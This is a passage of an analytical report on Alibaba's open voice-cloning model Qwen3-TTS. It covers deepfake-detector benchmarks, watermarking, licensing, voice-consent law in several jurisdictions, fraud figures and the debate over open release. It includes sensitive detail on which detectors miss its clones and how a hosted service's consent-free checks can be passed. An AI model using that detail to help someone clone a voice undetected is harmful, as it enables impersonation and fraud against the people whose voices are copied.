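| WavLM-ECAPA | 26.7% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| SQ-LLM | 28.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| TCM-ADD | 35.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 41.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Wav2Vec2-ECAPA | 41.3% | 32.0% | 13.7% |
| XLSR-SLS | 46.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
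| RawNet2 | 47.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 49.3% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Median | 41.3% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

A detector's success with one model is a poor guide to how it will do with another. RawGAT-ST missed two of 300 clones from XTTS-v2 but 124 from Qwen3-TTS. The standard error of the best result is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show which of the top three detectors is best for Qwen3-TTS. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test used only ten speakers.

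Qwen3-TTS's clones had the highest median EER of the 18 models, but they were not clearly the hardest to detect. MGM-Omni's clones had a higher EER than Qwen3-TTS's with seven of the nine detectors, and a higher average (41.7% compared with 38.0%). MGM-Omni's median was lower, at 34.7%, because its results fall into a low group and a high group. Spark-TTS and CosyVoice 2 had average EERs close to that of Qwen3-TTS.

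Jin and colleagues also report accuracy, which they say they measured at each detector's own standard threshold where it had one. But for eight of the nine detectors, the accuracy for Qwen3-TTS is within 0.2 points of 100 minus the EER, and for the ninth, XLSR-SLS, it is 1.2 points higher. This suggests Jin and colleagues mostly used the EER threshold instead. If so, RVCBench doesn't show how the detectors would perform at their standard thresholds.

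The real and cloned clips also differed in content. All the real clips were of VCTK sentences, while two thirds of the clones were of scam scripts. In a related test in the benchmark, Qwen3-TTS took an average of 27 seconds to read a scam script and three seconds to read a VCTK sentence. Jin and colleagues warn that the detectors may have reacted partly to such differences. This could have raised or lowered the error rates.

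### How good were the clones in the same benchmark?

Qwen3-TTS was also one of the best cloning models in RVCBench by automatic scores. One of these scores, a predicted rating from 1 to 5, estimates how natural listeners would find the speech.

| Test | Speaker similarity | Predicted rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks (LibriTTS) | 0.61 | 4.39 | 5% |
| English sentences (VCTK) | 0.62 | 4.30 | 1% |
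| Mandarin | 0.72 | 2.92 | 13% |
| Between English and Mandarin | 0.67 | 4.14 | 12% |

On RVCBench, Qwen3-TTS had the highest or joint-highest similarity in both English tests and between languages. It also had the lowest error rate of the 18 models in the two tests with Mandarin. Its 13% error rate is far above the 1% or so from Seed-TTS, probably in large part because RVCBench uses a general speech recogniser and counts Chinese words instead of characters. RVCBench also measures similarity with a different network than Alibaba's, so its scores are not comparable with Alibaba's 0.775.

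The cross-language average combines two very different error rates, 4% from English to Mandarin and 20% from Mandarin to English. The second figure has a standard error of 11 points, so a few very bad clips may account for most of it.

#### A second voice in the reference recording

The clearest weakness appeared when Jin and colleagues mixed another person's speech into the reference recording. The first column gives the loudness of the target speaker relative to the other person.

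| Relative loudness | Speaker similarity | Predicted rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB louder | 0.60 | 4.31 | 10% |
| 5 dB louder | 0.54 | 4.20 | 20% |
| Equal | 0.42 | 3.59 | 67% |
| 5 dB quieter | 0.24 | 2.52 | 239% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, so the model must have produced a lot of speech that was not in the text. Its rate was the highest of the 18 models. IndexTTS stayed at 4% throughout, although its clones also lost much of their similarity. In-context cloning may partly explain Qwen3-TTS's errors. The second voice adds words that are missing from the transcript, and Baroudi and colleagues found that even one wrong word in a transcript can lead to hallucinations.

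#### Difficult texts and compressed audio

Jin and colleagues also had the models read texts full of symbols and codes that are awkward to say aloud. Qwen3-TTS had an error rate of 40% on these texts, compared with 1% on ordinary VCTK sentences. Only three of the other 17 models did better, with rates of 32% to 34%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a string of symbols often has no single correct pronunciation.

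Scam scripts caused much less trouble. The model misread 7% of the words, and the voice similarity was 0.66. Gemini, as judge, gave the clips 2.17 out of 3 for matching the emotion of the text, the best result of the 18 but well below the 2.96 for VCTK sentences.

Finally, the researchers compressed the clones and compared them with the originals. Similarity was 0.93 to 0.99 with common audio formats such as MP3, but fell to 0.71 over a simulated phone line. The error rate there stayed at 2%, so the words remained clear even though the voice was harder to match.

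### Cloned Brazilian politicians

Gris and colleagues selected 2,000 real clips of 40 speakers, balanced by gender and region, from recordings of the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies. They then had ten systems imitate the speakers, with each system producing 2,000 clips. Five of them, including Qwen3-TTS, generate speech from text, and the other five convert one person's recording into another person's voice.

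The researchers tried three detectors. AASIST and its smaller version flagged most of the fakes, but they also flagged 90% and 95% of the real recordings, which makes them useless here. In the meeting test by Baroudi and colleagues, however, AASIST missed most of the Qwen3-TTS clones. The strongest of the three detectors was DF-Arena-1B, a billion-parameter network trained on fakes in several languages. The table shows its results for the five text-to-speech systems and automatic quality scores for their clones.

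| Cloning model | EER | Clones flagged | Predicted naturalness (1 to 5) | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 44.8% | 48.2% | 3.22 | 0.847 |
| VoxCPM2 | 41.1% | 60.9% | 2.52 | 0.819 |
| OmniVoice | 20.3% | 100.0% | 2.68 | 0.852 |
| Chatterbox | 14.0% | 100.0% | 2.98 | 0.802 |
| XTTS-v2 | 13.1% | 100.0% | 2.46 | 0.687 |

Qwen3-TTS had the highest equal error rate of the ten systems. At its standard setting, the detector flagged 48.2% of the clones but also 42.0% of the real recordings, so a flag was weak evidence that a clip was fake. The detector scored a randomly chosen Qwen3-TTS clone higher than a randomly chosen real clip only 55% of the time.

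Detectors often do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and Gris and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from the properties of each generator. But all ten systems generated Portuguese speech, so language alone doesn't explain why the detector caught every clone from XTTS-v2 and fewer than half from Qwen3-TTS.

Sound quality doesn't explain the differences in detection either. Qwen3-TTS had the highest predicted naturalness, but VoxCPM2 scored lower than Chatterbox and OmniVoice, and its clones still got past the detector far more often than theirs. OmniVoice's clones were the most similar to the real speakers, but the detector flagged all of them.

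### A commercial detector with much better results

Resemble AI, which sells both speech synthesis and deepfake detection, has tested its own detector on Qwen3-TTS. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to show that the detector works equally well regardless of what is said or who is speaking.

Researchers collected 5,120 real recordings of American speakers and generated 5,120 fakes with eight open cloning models, including the 1.7B and 0.6B versions of Qwen3-TTS. A detector caught about 99.5% of the fakes and correctly identified 97% of the real recordings as real.

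The paper doesn't break these figures down by model, but they set a lower limit. The detector missed about 25 fakes in total, and each model produced 640, so the two Qwen3-TTS models together produced 1,280. Even if every missed fake came from Qwen3-TTS, the detection rate would be

1 − 25 / 1,280 = 98%

This is far better than any result in the two academic studies. But three of the paper's four authors work at Resemble AI, which has an interest in a good result, and two of the eight cloning models are the company's own. The clips were new to the detector, but the paper doesn't report whether its training data included other clips from the same models, which would make the task much easier. The real recordings were 48 kHz stereo files, and the paper doesn't mention converting the real and fake clips to a common format, so format differences may have helped the detector.

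The tests also used different speakers, texts and recordings, so they don't show how much better this detector is than the free ones. But they suggest that Qwen3-TTS clones still contain traces that software can find. An independent test of commercial and free detectors on the same clips would give a better comparison.

Even a 3% false alarm rate matters when fakes are rare. Suppose that one phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice. Resemble AI's detector would almost certainly catch it, but would also flag about 30 of the 999 real calls:

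999 × 0.03 = 30

Only about one alarm in 31 would be correct. The best free detector in RVCBench, with an EER of 25.7%, would raise about 256 false alarms and miss the clone one time in four. A bank could use the first system to decide which calls to check further, but it couldn't safely block every caller it flags.

### People now doubt real recordings more

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether single clips were real or fake. The players gave 35,532 answers, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. The paper compares the results with those of a similar game from 2021, which had 472 players and 13 systems. Müller also works at Resemble AI.

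| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The paper's text doesn't name Qwen3-TTS, so it is unclear whether it was among the 138 systems. In the closest result, players identified 65.9% of fakes from systems that, like Qwen3-TTS, use a language model to predict audio codes. Only commercial services fooled players more often, with 61.3% of their fakes identified.

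Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis but have become more suspicious of all recordings. The figures support the second claim better than the first. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have identified more of the fakes correctly, but their accuracy on fakes fell slightly.

A standard measure called sensitivity separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. If z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

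sensitivity = z(fakes called fake) − z(real clips called fake)

2021: 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21

2026: 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92

Random guessing would give a score of 0. By this rough calculation, players became more suspicious and worse at telling fakes from real speech. The fakes had improved, and the game also used the more convincing systems more often. Part of the change may come from the real clips, some of which came from newer collections.

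Players improved slightly with practice, from 67.0% correct in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than 15, with the game revealing the answer each time. The researchers' own detector was right in 94.5% of rounds. It combines an AASIST network with features from Wav2Vec 2.0, a general speech network, and was trained on public and internal data. Its lowest accuracy for any type of generator was 83.7%, on fakes from the language-model systems.

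### Could a watermark identify the clones?

An audio watermark is a signal that software adds to generated speech. People can't normally hear it, but a matching program can find it. Because the program looks for a known signal, it avoids the main problem with detectors, which is that they depend on predicting what traces a new model might leave.

It is not established whether Alibaba watermarks Qwen3-TTS speech, either in the released code or in its hosted service. A watermark would be harder to avoid in the hosted service, where Alibaba can mark every recording on its own servers before a customer receives it. With the open models, any marking step runs on the user's computer, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows users to change the software. They can therefore remove the step or run the weights with other software that lacks it.

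A watermark in openly released code would mainly help identify audio from users who have no reason to hide that it is synthetic, such as a publisher required to label it. Finding the mark would be good evidence that a clip is synthetic if others can't easily forge it, but failing to find it would not show that the clip is real.

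## What do the licence and the law say about copying a voice?

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use Qwen3-TTS for any purpose, but it does not give users permission to copy another person's voice. Whether they need that person's consent depends on the country. China protects voices directly, the EU's AI Act mainly requires labels, and the United States has a federal rule on phone calls and varying state laws. Most of these rules apply to the person who publishes a clip or the company that runs a service, and few clearly apply to a developer that offers a model for download.

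### What Apache 2.0 allows and requires

The licence, listed in SPDX's catalogue of software licences as *Apache License 2.0*, dates from 2004, long before voice cloning became easy. It lets users copy, change, publish and sell the software without paying, and build it into commercial products. The permission is irrevocable, so Alibaba can't withdraw it from people who dislike its later terms or whom it suspects of misuse.

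The licence also covers patents, so Alibaba cannot sue users for infringing its patents by running the models. A user who sues anyone on the grounds that the software infringes a patent loses this protection.

The licence's conditions apply only to people who pass the software on. They must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may not use Alibaba's trademarks, except to describe where the software came from. Someone who runs the model at home or publishes only the finished audio has none of these duties.

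Apache 2.0 contains no list of forbidden uses, so using Qwen3-TTS for fraud is a crime but does not breach the licence. Some other AI licences, such as the OpenRAIL family, ban uses like deception or impersonation, which gives the developer a contractual claim against offenders.

The licence also doesn't cover anyone's voice. Alibaba can license only rights that it holds, and it holds none in the voice of a user's colleague. Alibaba also doesn't guarantee that using the software respects other people's rights, and it leaves that risk with the user. This matters even for people who never clone a voice, because Alibaba has not disclosed who the preset speakers are or where the training recordings came from.

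The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* has no section on misuse. The Qwen team says in the conclusion that it released the models openly to speed up research and to help others build more natural and accessible ways of using computers.

### Alibaba's terms for its hosted service

Customers who clone voices on Alibaba's own servers have to accept stricter terms, but Alibaba's documentation describes no check that the speaker has agreed.

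The strictest terms apply to free trials on Model Studio, the company's online platform for AI models. Alibaba Cloud requires trial users to guarantee that the recording they upload is of their own voice. Another person's consent is not enough to allow use of their voice, and recordings of children are banned. Users may use the clone only to evaluate the model, and may not remove any "AI-generated" label the service adds. Alibaba promises to delete the recording once the clone is ready.

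Paying customers may clone other people's voices, but Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen voice cloning API Reference*, last updated in February 2026, makes them responsible for having the legal rights to the voice. A request must include the recording, a name for the new voice and the model that will use it, and there is no field for proof of consent.

The service does check recordings in two ways. If the customer supplies a transcript, the server compares it with the audio and rejects the request when they differ too much. Cloning also fails if the recording contains political, pornographic or violent material. Neither check identifies the speaker, so a recording of a colleague discussing the weather would pass.

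The customer currently supplies both the recording and the transcript, so an old clip from a video can pass the transcript check. Alibaba could turn the check into a consent check by choosing a new sentence for the speaker to record, such as "I agree to the copying of my voice".

The price is no obstacle to misuse. In February, Alibaba charged one cent per cloned voice, after 1,000 free attempts in the first 90 days. An account can hold up to 1,000 voices, which would cost $10 at full price.

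Alibaba Cloud has clearer rules on consent for another product, a feature for automated phone calls that uses CosyVoice, not Qwen3-TTS. The feature's guide, *Custom Voice*, requires customers to get the explicit consent of the person they recorded and rules out celebrity voices. It doesn't explain how Alibaba recognises a celebrity.

Alibaba's newer help page, also titled *voice cloning*, covers later Qwen models and no longer lists Qwen3-TTS. It still warns that sensitive content makes cloning fail and still does not describe any step for proving consent.

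### China

#### A right to one's own voice

Article 1023 of China's Civil Code extends the protection of a person's image to their voice, with any necessary adjustments. The rules on images, in Article 1019, forbid making, using or publishing someone's image without consent, unless another law allows it, and forbid forging an image with information technology. These rules apply to anyone who makes or uses a copy of a voice, whether a company or a private person.

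The Beijing Internet Court applied this to AI on 23 April 2024. A case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, calls the plaintiff Yin and the companies A to E (WIPO, 2025). Yin had made a recording for Company A, which passed it to Company B. Company B used it to build software that could read any text in Yin's voice, then sold the software to Company C, which included it in its own product. Yin found out after hearing the voice in other people's short videos.

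The court held that Yin's rights extended to the synthetic voice because people could recognise Yin from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Recognition by people in the relevant field is enough, so the protection isn't limited to celebrities.

Companies A, B and C had all infringed Yin's rights. A and B together had to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), less than half of the 600,000 Yin had claimed. B and C had to apologise, but C owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that the voice was properly licensed.

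In May 2025, the Supreme People's Court included the ruling in a group of model cases on the Civil Code, China Daily and the National Law Review reported. Such cases guide lower courts but do not formally bind them.

The ruling is a clear warning to anyone who sells a clone of a particular person's voice. It is a weaker guide to Alibaba's position, because Company B's product contained Yin's voice, while the Base models copy whatever voice is in the recording the user supplies.

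#### Consent and labels

China also regulates the use of AI to generate or alter text, sound and images, which its law calls "deep synthesis". The rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), took effect in January 2023. They distinguish between companies that provide a service, "technical supporters" that help them, and users.

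Under Article 14, providers and technical supporters that offer voice editing must prompt users to notify the person whose voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. They don't have to verify that users have done so. Providers must also check users' real identities, for example through a phone number, and label synthetic speech that could mislead the public.

These rules apply to internet services, so it is unclear how they apply to downloadable models. Alibaba is a provider when it clones a voice on its own servers. If another company builds a cloning website with Qwen3-TTS, that company is the provider, and Alibaba might count as its technical supporter. A person who runs the model at home is arguably not using a service, so nobody has to prompt them to get the speaker's consent, but the Civil Code still requires them to get it.

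Article 15 may come closer to covering the release, because it requires providers and technical supporters to carry out a security assessment when they supply tools for generating voices. The technical report mentions no such assessment, though Alibaba may have done one without publishing it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out more detailed labelling rules, which four government bodies issued in March 2025 and which have applied since 1 September 2025. For audio, a service must add a spoken notice or a distinctive sound, and put information about the source in the file's metadata. It may leave out the audible label if the user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the clip.

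People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Platforms must look for the metadata and mark the post accordingly. If a file has no metadata and the user declares nothing, the platform can mark it as suspected AI content when it finds other signs. A clip from a home copy of Qwen3-TTS may well have no metadata, and platforms would probably miss many such clips, given the poor results of free detectors.

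Training a model on voices may also require consent. In slides published by WIPO, a speaker on Chinese law points out that a national standard classes voiceprints as sensitive personal information. The speaker concludes that a developer must tell singers how it will use their voices and get their explicit consent before extracting voiceprints for training. It is not known whether Alibaba did this.

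### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets one transparency duty for the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and another for the "deployer", which uses it.

The provider of a system that generates audio must mark the output so that software can recognise it as synthetic, and the marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The deployer must tell the audience when a clip is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely seem authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice is enough. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

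Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then get more time to add the machine-readable marking. The European Commission proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026. Qwen3-TTS came out in January, so under that agreement its grace period has just ended. The extra time never applied to the deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes.

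Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of the Act, but not those covered by Article 50.

Whether the duty covers Qwen3-TTS is still open to argument, because it applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. Alibaba could argue that it released only the model weights and that whoever builds an application with them is the provider. But it also released software to run them, which looks much more like a complete system. Qwen describes a command that starts a web page on the user's computer, where the user can try the models without writing code.

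The Act covers free products if a company supplies them as part of its business. This weakens another argument Alibaba could make, that a free download isn't a commercial product. Qwen uses the project page to promote Alibaba's paid API, which strengthens the case that Alibaba supplied this release as part of its business. No court is known to have decided the question.

Regulators have yet to show how strictly they will apply the robustness requirement to open models, whose users can remove any mark.

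The deployer's duties don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A shop that uses a cloned voice in an advertisement has to disclose it, but a teenager who makes a joke clip for friends does not. Other laws, such as data protection and defamation law, may still apply to the teenager.

### The United States

The clearest federal rule concerns phone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones, count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore need prior consent from the person they call, except in emergencies and a few other cases. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

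The caller must get consent from the person who answers the phone, not the person whose voice was cloned. A company could clone an actor's voice without permission and still comply with this rule if its customers had agreed to artificial-voice calls. The ruling doesn't cover clips posted online.

The FCC issued the ruling weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, discouraging them from voting in the state's primary. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which was already illegal regardless of how he had made the voice.

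Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects a person's voice. It covers any sound, recorded or simulated, that people can readily identify with a particular individual. Anyone who publishes a person's voice knowing that the person has not authorised it can be sued. The Act exempts uses such as news, commentary and satire to the extent that the constitutional right to free speech protects them.

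The law also allows lawsuits against developers, which is unusual. It covers anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The Base models' main function is cloning, and they work equally well whether or not the speaker has consented. Alibaba would say that unauthorised copying is a misuse of the software, not its purpose. A plaintiff might reply that the software has no consent check, so unauthorised copying is as much its function as authorised copying. The wording seems to favour Alibaba, but there is no known ruling on an open voice model.

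The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in both houses of Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It would let people sue those who publish unauthorised digital replicas of them, and would require platforms to remove such replicas after a complaint. Developers would be liable mainly for products designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, so this liability would probably not extend to a general tool like Qwen3-TTS. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

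### An example: cloning a colleague

Suppose an employee takes ten seconds of a colleague's voice from a recorded meeting, clones it at home with Qwen3-TTS, and makes a clip in which the colleague appears to announce his resignation. The employee posts the clip publicly without labelling it as AI-generated or asking the colleague's permission.

The employee has not broken the Apache licence, since it doesn't restrict how the software is used. Whether the employee has broken the other rules depends on where this happens.

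| | China | European Union | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Infringes the colleague's right to his voice; also breaks the duty to declare AI content | Probably exempt from the AI Act as a private user, but data protection law is likely to apply | Liable for knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice, unless an exception such as satire applies |
| Alibaba | No clear breach, because the consent and labelling rules are for services | In breach if the release counts as an AI system and its output has no machine-readable mark | Liable only if unauthorised copying is the software's primary purpose |
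| Platform | Must check for AI labels and mark the post | Must deal with the colleague's complaint and remove illegal content | Exposed mainly if it knows that the colleague did not agree |

In China, making the clip may be an infringement even if the employee never posts it, because the Civil Code covers making an image as well as publishing it. If the employee refuses a court order to apologise, the court can publish the judgment at the employee's expense under Article 1000 of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (China Justice Observer).

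In the EU, posting the clip matters. Data protection law exempts purely personal and household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice decided in the 2003 Lindqvist case that the exemption does not cover publishing information about colleagues on a website open to everyone. The colleague could also rely on national laws that protect reputation and personality, which vary between member states.

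In the United States, the FCC's ruling doesn't apply because nobody made a phone call. Outside Tennessee, the outcome depends on the state, and many states protect a person's voice only against commercial use. The colleague might still sue for defamation if the false resignation damaged his reputation.

The employee's liability would be much clearer if they used the clip to deceive someone for money. Using the cloned voice to persuade the company's accountant to transfer funds is fraud in all of these places, whether or not the clip is labelled.

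### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024. Of that, $2.95 billion was lost to scams in which the criminal posed as someone else, such as a relative, a bank or a government agency. The commission doesn't record how many of these scams used a synthetic voice.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has begun to count complaints that involve AI. For 2025, it reported about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses reported to the centre that year. The count covers fake texts, images and videos as well as voices. It also depends on victims realising that AI was involved, so the true number could be much higher.

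No fraud is known to have been traced to Qwen3-TTS. This is only weak evidence that criminals don't use it, because a phone call may not be recorded, and a recording rarely shows which model produced the voice. Police also have little reason to identify the software if they can find the money or the caller.

### The debate over open release

Supporters of open voice models first cite access. A developer can build a game or a reading aid without paying for each sentence or depending on a company that might change its prices. People who are losing their speech to an illness can clone their voice from old recordings and keep using it even if the provider closes. Hosted services can also clone voices, some for free, but the user then depends on the company to stay in business and keep offering the service.

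Running Qwen3-TTS locally also protects privacy, because neither the text nor the voice recording, which can identify a person, has to leave the user's computer. Customers of a hosted service have to trust the company's promises, such as Alibaba's promise to delete trial recordings. But the same privacy protects criminals, because no company can see what they generate.

Research is a stronger argument for open release. Jin and colleagues and Gris and colleagues could generate hundreds or thousands of clones for their detection tests because they had the models. Developers of detectors also need such samples to train their systems. The model's developer could instead give researchers access under an agreement, but that would exclude many smaller groups and let the developer decide who tests its product.

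The main objection is that open release gives fraudsters a free tool that requires no account or identity check and keeps no record of use. A common reply is that hosted services don't stop them either. In 2025, the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six companies' voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against cloning someone without consent. Typically, the user only had to tick a box. But a company that hosts the service can still act after misuse. According to press reports, the maker of the fake Biden call used ElevenLabs, which suspended the account.

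Supporters also argue that one more model makes little difference when criminals could already download XTTS-v2, F5-TTS or Chatterbox. This would be convincing if the models were equally good, but Qwen3-TTS fooled listeners far more often than those three. The argument is stronger now than in January 2026 because other open models have caught up, but each release justified this way makes it easier for the next developer to make the same argument.

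The other main objection is that nobody can recall an open model. If a hosted service turns out to be dangerous, its owner can add a check or switch it off within hours. Alibaba could delete every official copy of Qwen3-TTS, but the licence allows anyone who has already downloaded the models to keep sharing them.

#### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

In 2025, Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, an open voice model it had released that August under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Unlike Alibaba, Microsoft had described its model as a research tool and named impersonation without consent as an unacceptable use. It had also added an audible notice and a hidden watermark to the generated speech.

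In early September, Microsoft disabled the project's page on GitHub. It said people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose, but gave no details. When the page returned, the code for the original text-to-speech model was missing.

By then, other developers had copied the code and weights, and they continued to distribute them legally under the original licence. VibeVoice 1.5B was still on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in summer 2026. The withdrawal probably made the model harder for casual users to find and ended Microsoft's support for it, but it could not stop anyone determined to use it.

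In December 2025, Microsoft released the weights for its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, with a set of ready-made voices. It left out the part that turns a new recording into a voice, and gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason. Developers who wanted another voice had to contact the company.

Alibaba could have done something similar by releasing CustomVoice and VoiceDesign without Base. Users could still have run preset and invented voices on their own computers, but people who had lost their speech could not have restored their own voice. The protection would also have been incomplete, because CustomVoice accepts speaker embeddings, as Ronacher found. A skilled developer could try to train a new encoder to produce them, though that takes far more work than uploading a three-second clip.

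## How does it compare with speech models released since?

Alibaba's newer model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, handles poor reference recordings much better than Qwen3-TTS, and it took first place on a public leaderboard in July 2026. But it reads clean sentences no more accurately than Qwen3-TTS, and Alibaba offers it only as a paid service. Fish Audio S2 and Higgs Audio v3, which users can download, speak many more languages than Qwen3-TTS and let users control how a cloned voice speaks. Their lead over Qwen3-TTS on shared tests depends heavily on who ran the tests.

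### Alibaba's successor

Alibaba launched Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS on 20 July 2026 in two versions, according to *阿里甩出“配音”神器* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Plus is for high-quality recordings, and Flash is for live conversation. Flash delivers its first audio after about 300 milliseconds, about three times the 97 milliseconds that Alibaba advertises for Qwen3-TTS. However, the Qwen3-TTS figure covers only computing time on internal software, while the Flash figure may include more of the delay that a customer experiences.

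The new model adds Arabic, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese to the ten languages of Qwen3-TTS and covers 20 Chinese dialects. Users can describe the delivery in their own words or insert any of 86 tags at a particular point in the text to add, for example, a gasp, a giggle or an angry tone. Both methods also work with cloned voices, whereas the Qwen3-TTS Base models have no documented way to control a cloned voice's delivery.

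Alibaba also doubled the sampling rate from 24 to 48 kHz. A recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the limit rises from 12 to 24 kHz, beyond human hearing. The difference is most audible in breaths and sharp consonants such as "s". But Tongyi Lab describes the 48 kHz output as part of fine-tuning the model on a particular speaker, so quick clones may not benefit.

The new model generates at most three minutes of speech in one pass, whereas Alibaba advertises more than ten for Qwen3-TTS.

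#### Design and training

Despite its name, the model descends from Alibaba's CosyVoice line. Tongyi Lab calls CosyVoice 3 the model's predecessor, and none of the paper's 15 authors are listed on the Qwen3-TTS report.

Its tokenizer also runs at 12.5 frames per second but produces one code per frame instead of 16. The encoder reduces each frame to ten numbers and rounds each number to one of three levels, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible codes. One code takes about 15.8 bits, so the bitrate is

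12.5 × 15.8 = 198 bits per second

This is less than a tenth of the 2,200 bits per second that Qwen3-TTS's 12Hz tokenizer uses. A code with so few bits can't describe a voice in detail, so the network that produces the sound works from the language model's internal state instead. That state is a long list of unrounded numbers, which can carry much more information about the voice and delivery.

The large codebook matters at this frame rate. In Tongyi Lab's experiments, halving the rate from 25 to 12.5 frames per second with a codebook of 6,561 entries raised the Chinese error rate from 1.45% to 2.59%. With 59,049 entries at the lower frame rate, the error rate was 1.23%.

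Training had five stages:

1. The language model and the sound-producing network learned separately.
2. They trained together, finishing on a smaller set of clean, expressive recordings.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the language model. The reward combined correct wording, plausible length, variety and natural pauses.
4. The sound-producing network learned to recover clean speech from bad reference recordings, including simulated phone calls, Bluetooth microphones, echoing rooms and hands over the microphone.
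5. Reinforcement learning improved the same network, with rewards for speaker similarity, intelligibility and the DNSMOS quality score.

Tongyi Lab disclosed more about its reward rules than the Qwen3-TTS team, which did not disclose its own. The disclosure also shows that Tongyi Lab trained its model on the kinds of measures used to test it.

#### Direct comparisons with Qwen3-TTS

Tongyi Lab compared the new model with the 1.7B Base model on several tests. The Seed-TTS figures for Qwen3-TTS come from Alibaba's earlier report.

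| Test | Qwen3-TTS | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS, error rate, Chinese | 0.77% | 0.84% |
| Seed-TTS, error rate, English | 1.24% | 1.54% |
| CV3-Eval, average error rate, ten shared languages | 4.86% | 4.40% |
| Cloning into another language, average error rate | 4.42% | 4.05% |
| Long texts, error rate, Chinese | 2.84% | 2.22% |
| Long texts, error rate, English | 4.81% | 5.00% |
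| Numbers, codes and formulas read correctly, Chinese | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Numbers, codes and formulas read correctly, English | 60.5% | 65.7% |
| Noisy reference, error rate | 2.01% | 1.18% |
| Noisy reference, speaker similarity | 0.656 | 0.761 |
| Echoing reference, error rate | 2.11% | 0.69% |
| Echoing reference, speaker similarity | 0.634 | 0.741 |

On ordinary texts with clean references, neither model is clearly more accurate. On CV3-Eval, Qwen3-TTS made fewer errors in Chinese, English, German and French, and its successor made fewer in the other six languages. More than half of the difference between their average error rates comes from Russian, where the rate was 7.40% for Qwen3-TTS and 4.68% for its successor.

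The gains with noisy and echoing recordings are larger, and they fit the purpose of the fourth training stage. They would matter to someone like Ronacher, whose conference clip was usable but hollow. The size of the similarity gain is less certain. Tongyi Lab measured it with the ERes2Net network and does not say which network it used for the similarity reward in training. If that was also ERes2Net, the test favours the new model. On Seed-TTS, the new model had the highest ERes2Net scores, but several rivals had higher WavLM scores.

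Alibaba said the new series had the lowest error rate in ten of 16 languages on CV3-Eval, according to 智东西, but in the paper's results the model ranks first in six. Alibaba may have counted Flash as well, since the paper reports only Plus.

The paper also includes a listening test, in which people preferred the new model to a "previous-gen baseline" for both its natural rhythm and how well it followed instructions. Tongyi Lab doesn't name the baseline, so it could be Qwen3-TTS or CosyVoice 3.

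### From open weights to a paid service

There is no sign that Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. The paper links to a demo page and doesn't mention a download. On 17 August, Alibaba Cloud announced that developers could use the model through an API or a subscription, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026).

Anyone who wants to run a Qwen speech-synthesis model on their own computer therefore still has to use the January release. Alibaba has not explained the decision. It had not stopped open releases altogether, since Yicai reported in a July headline that it was about to open-source another model, Qwen3.8.

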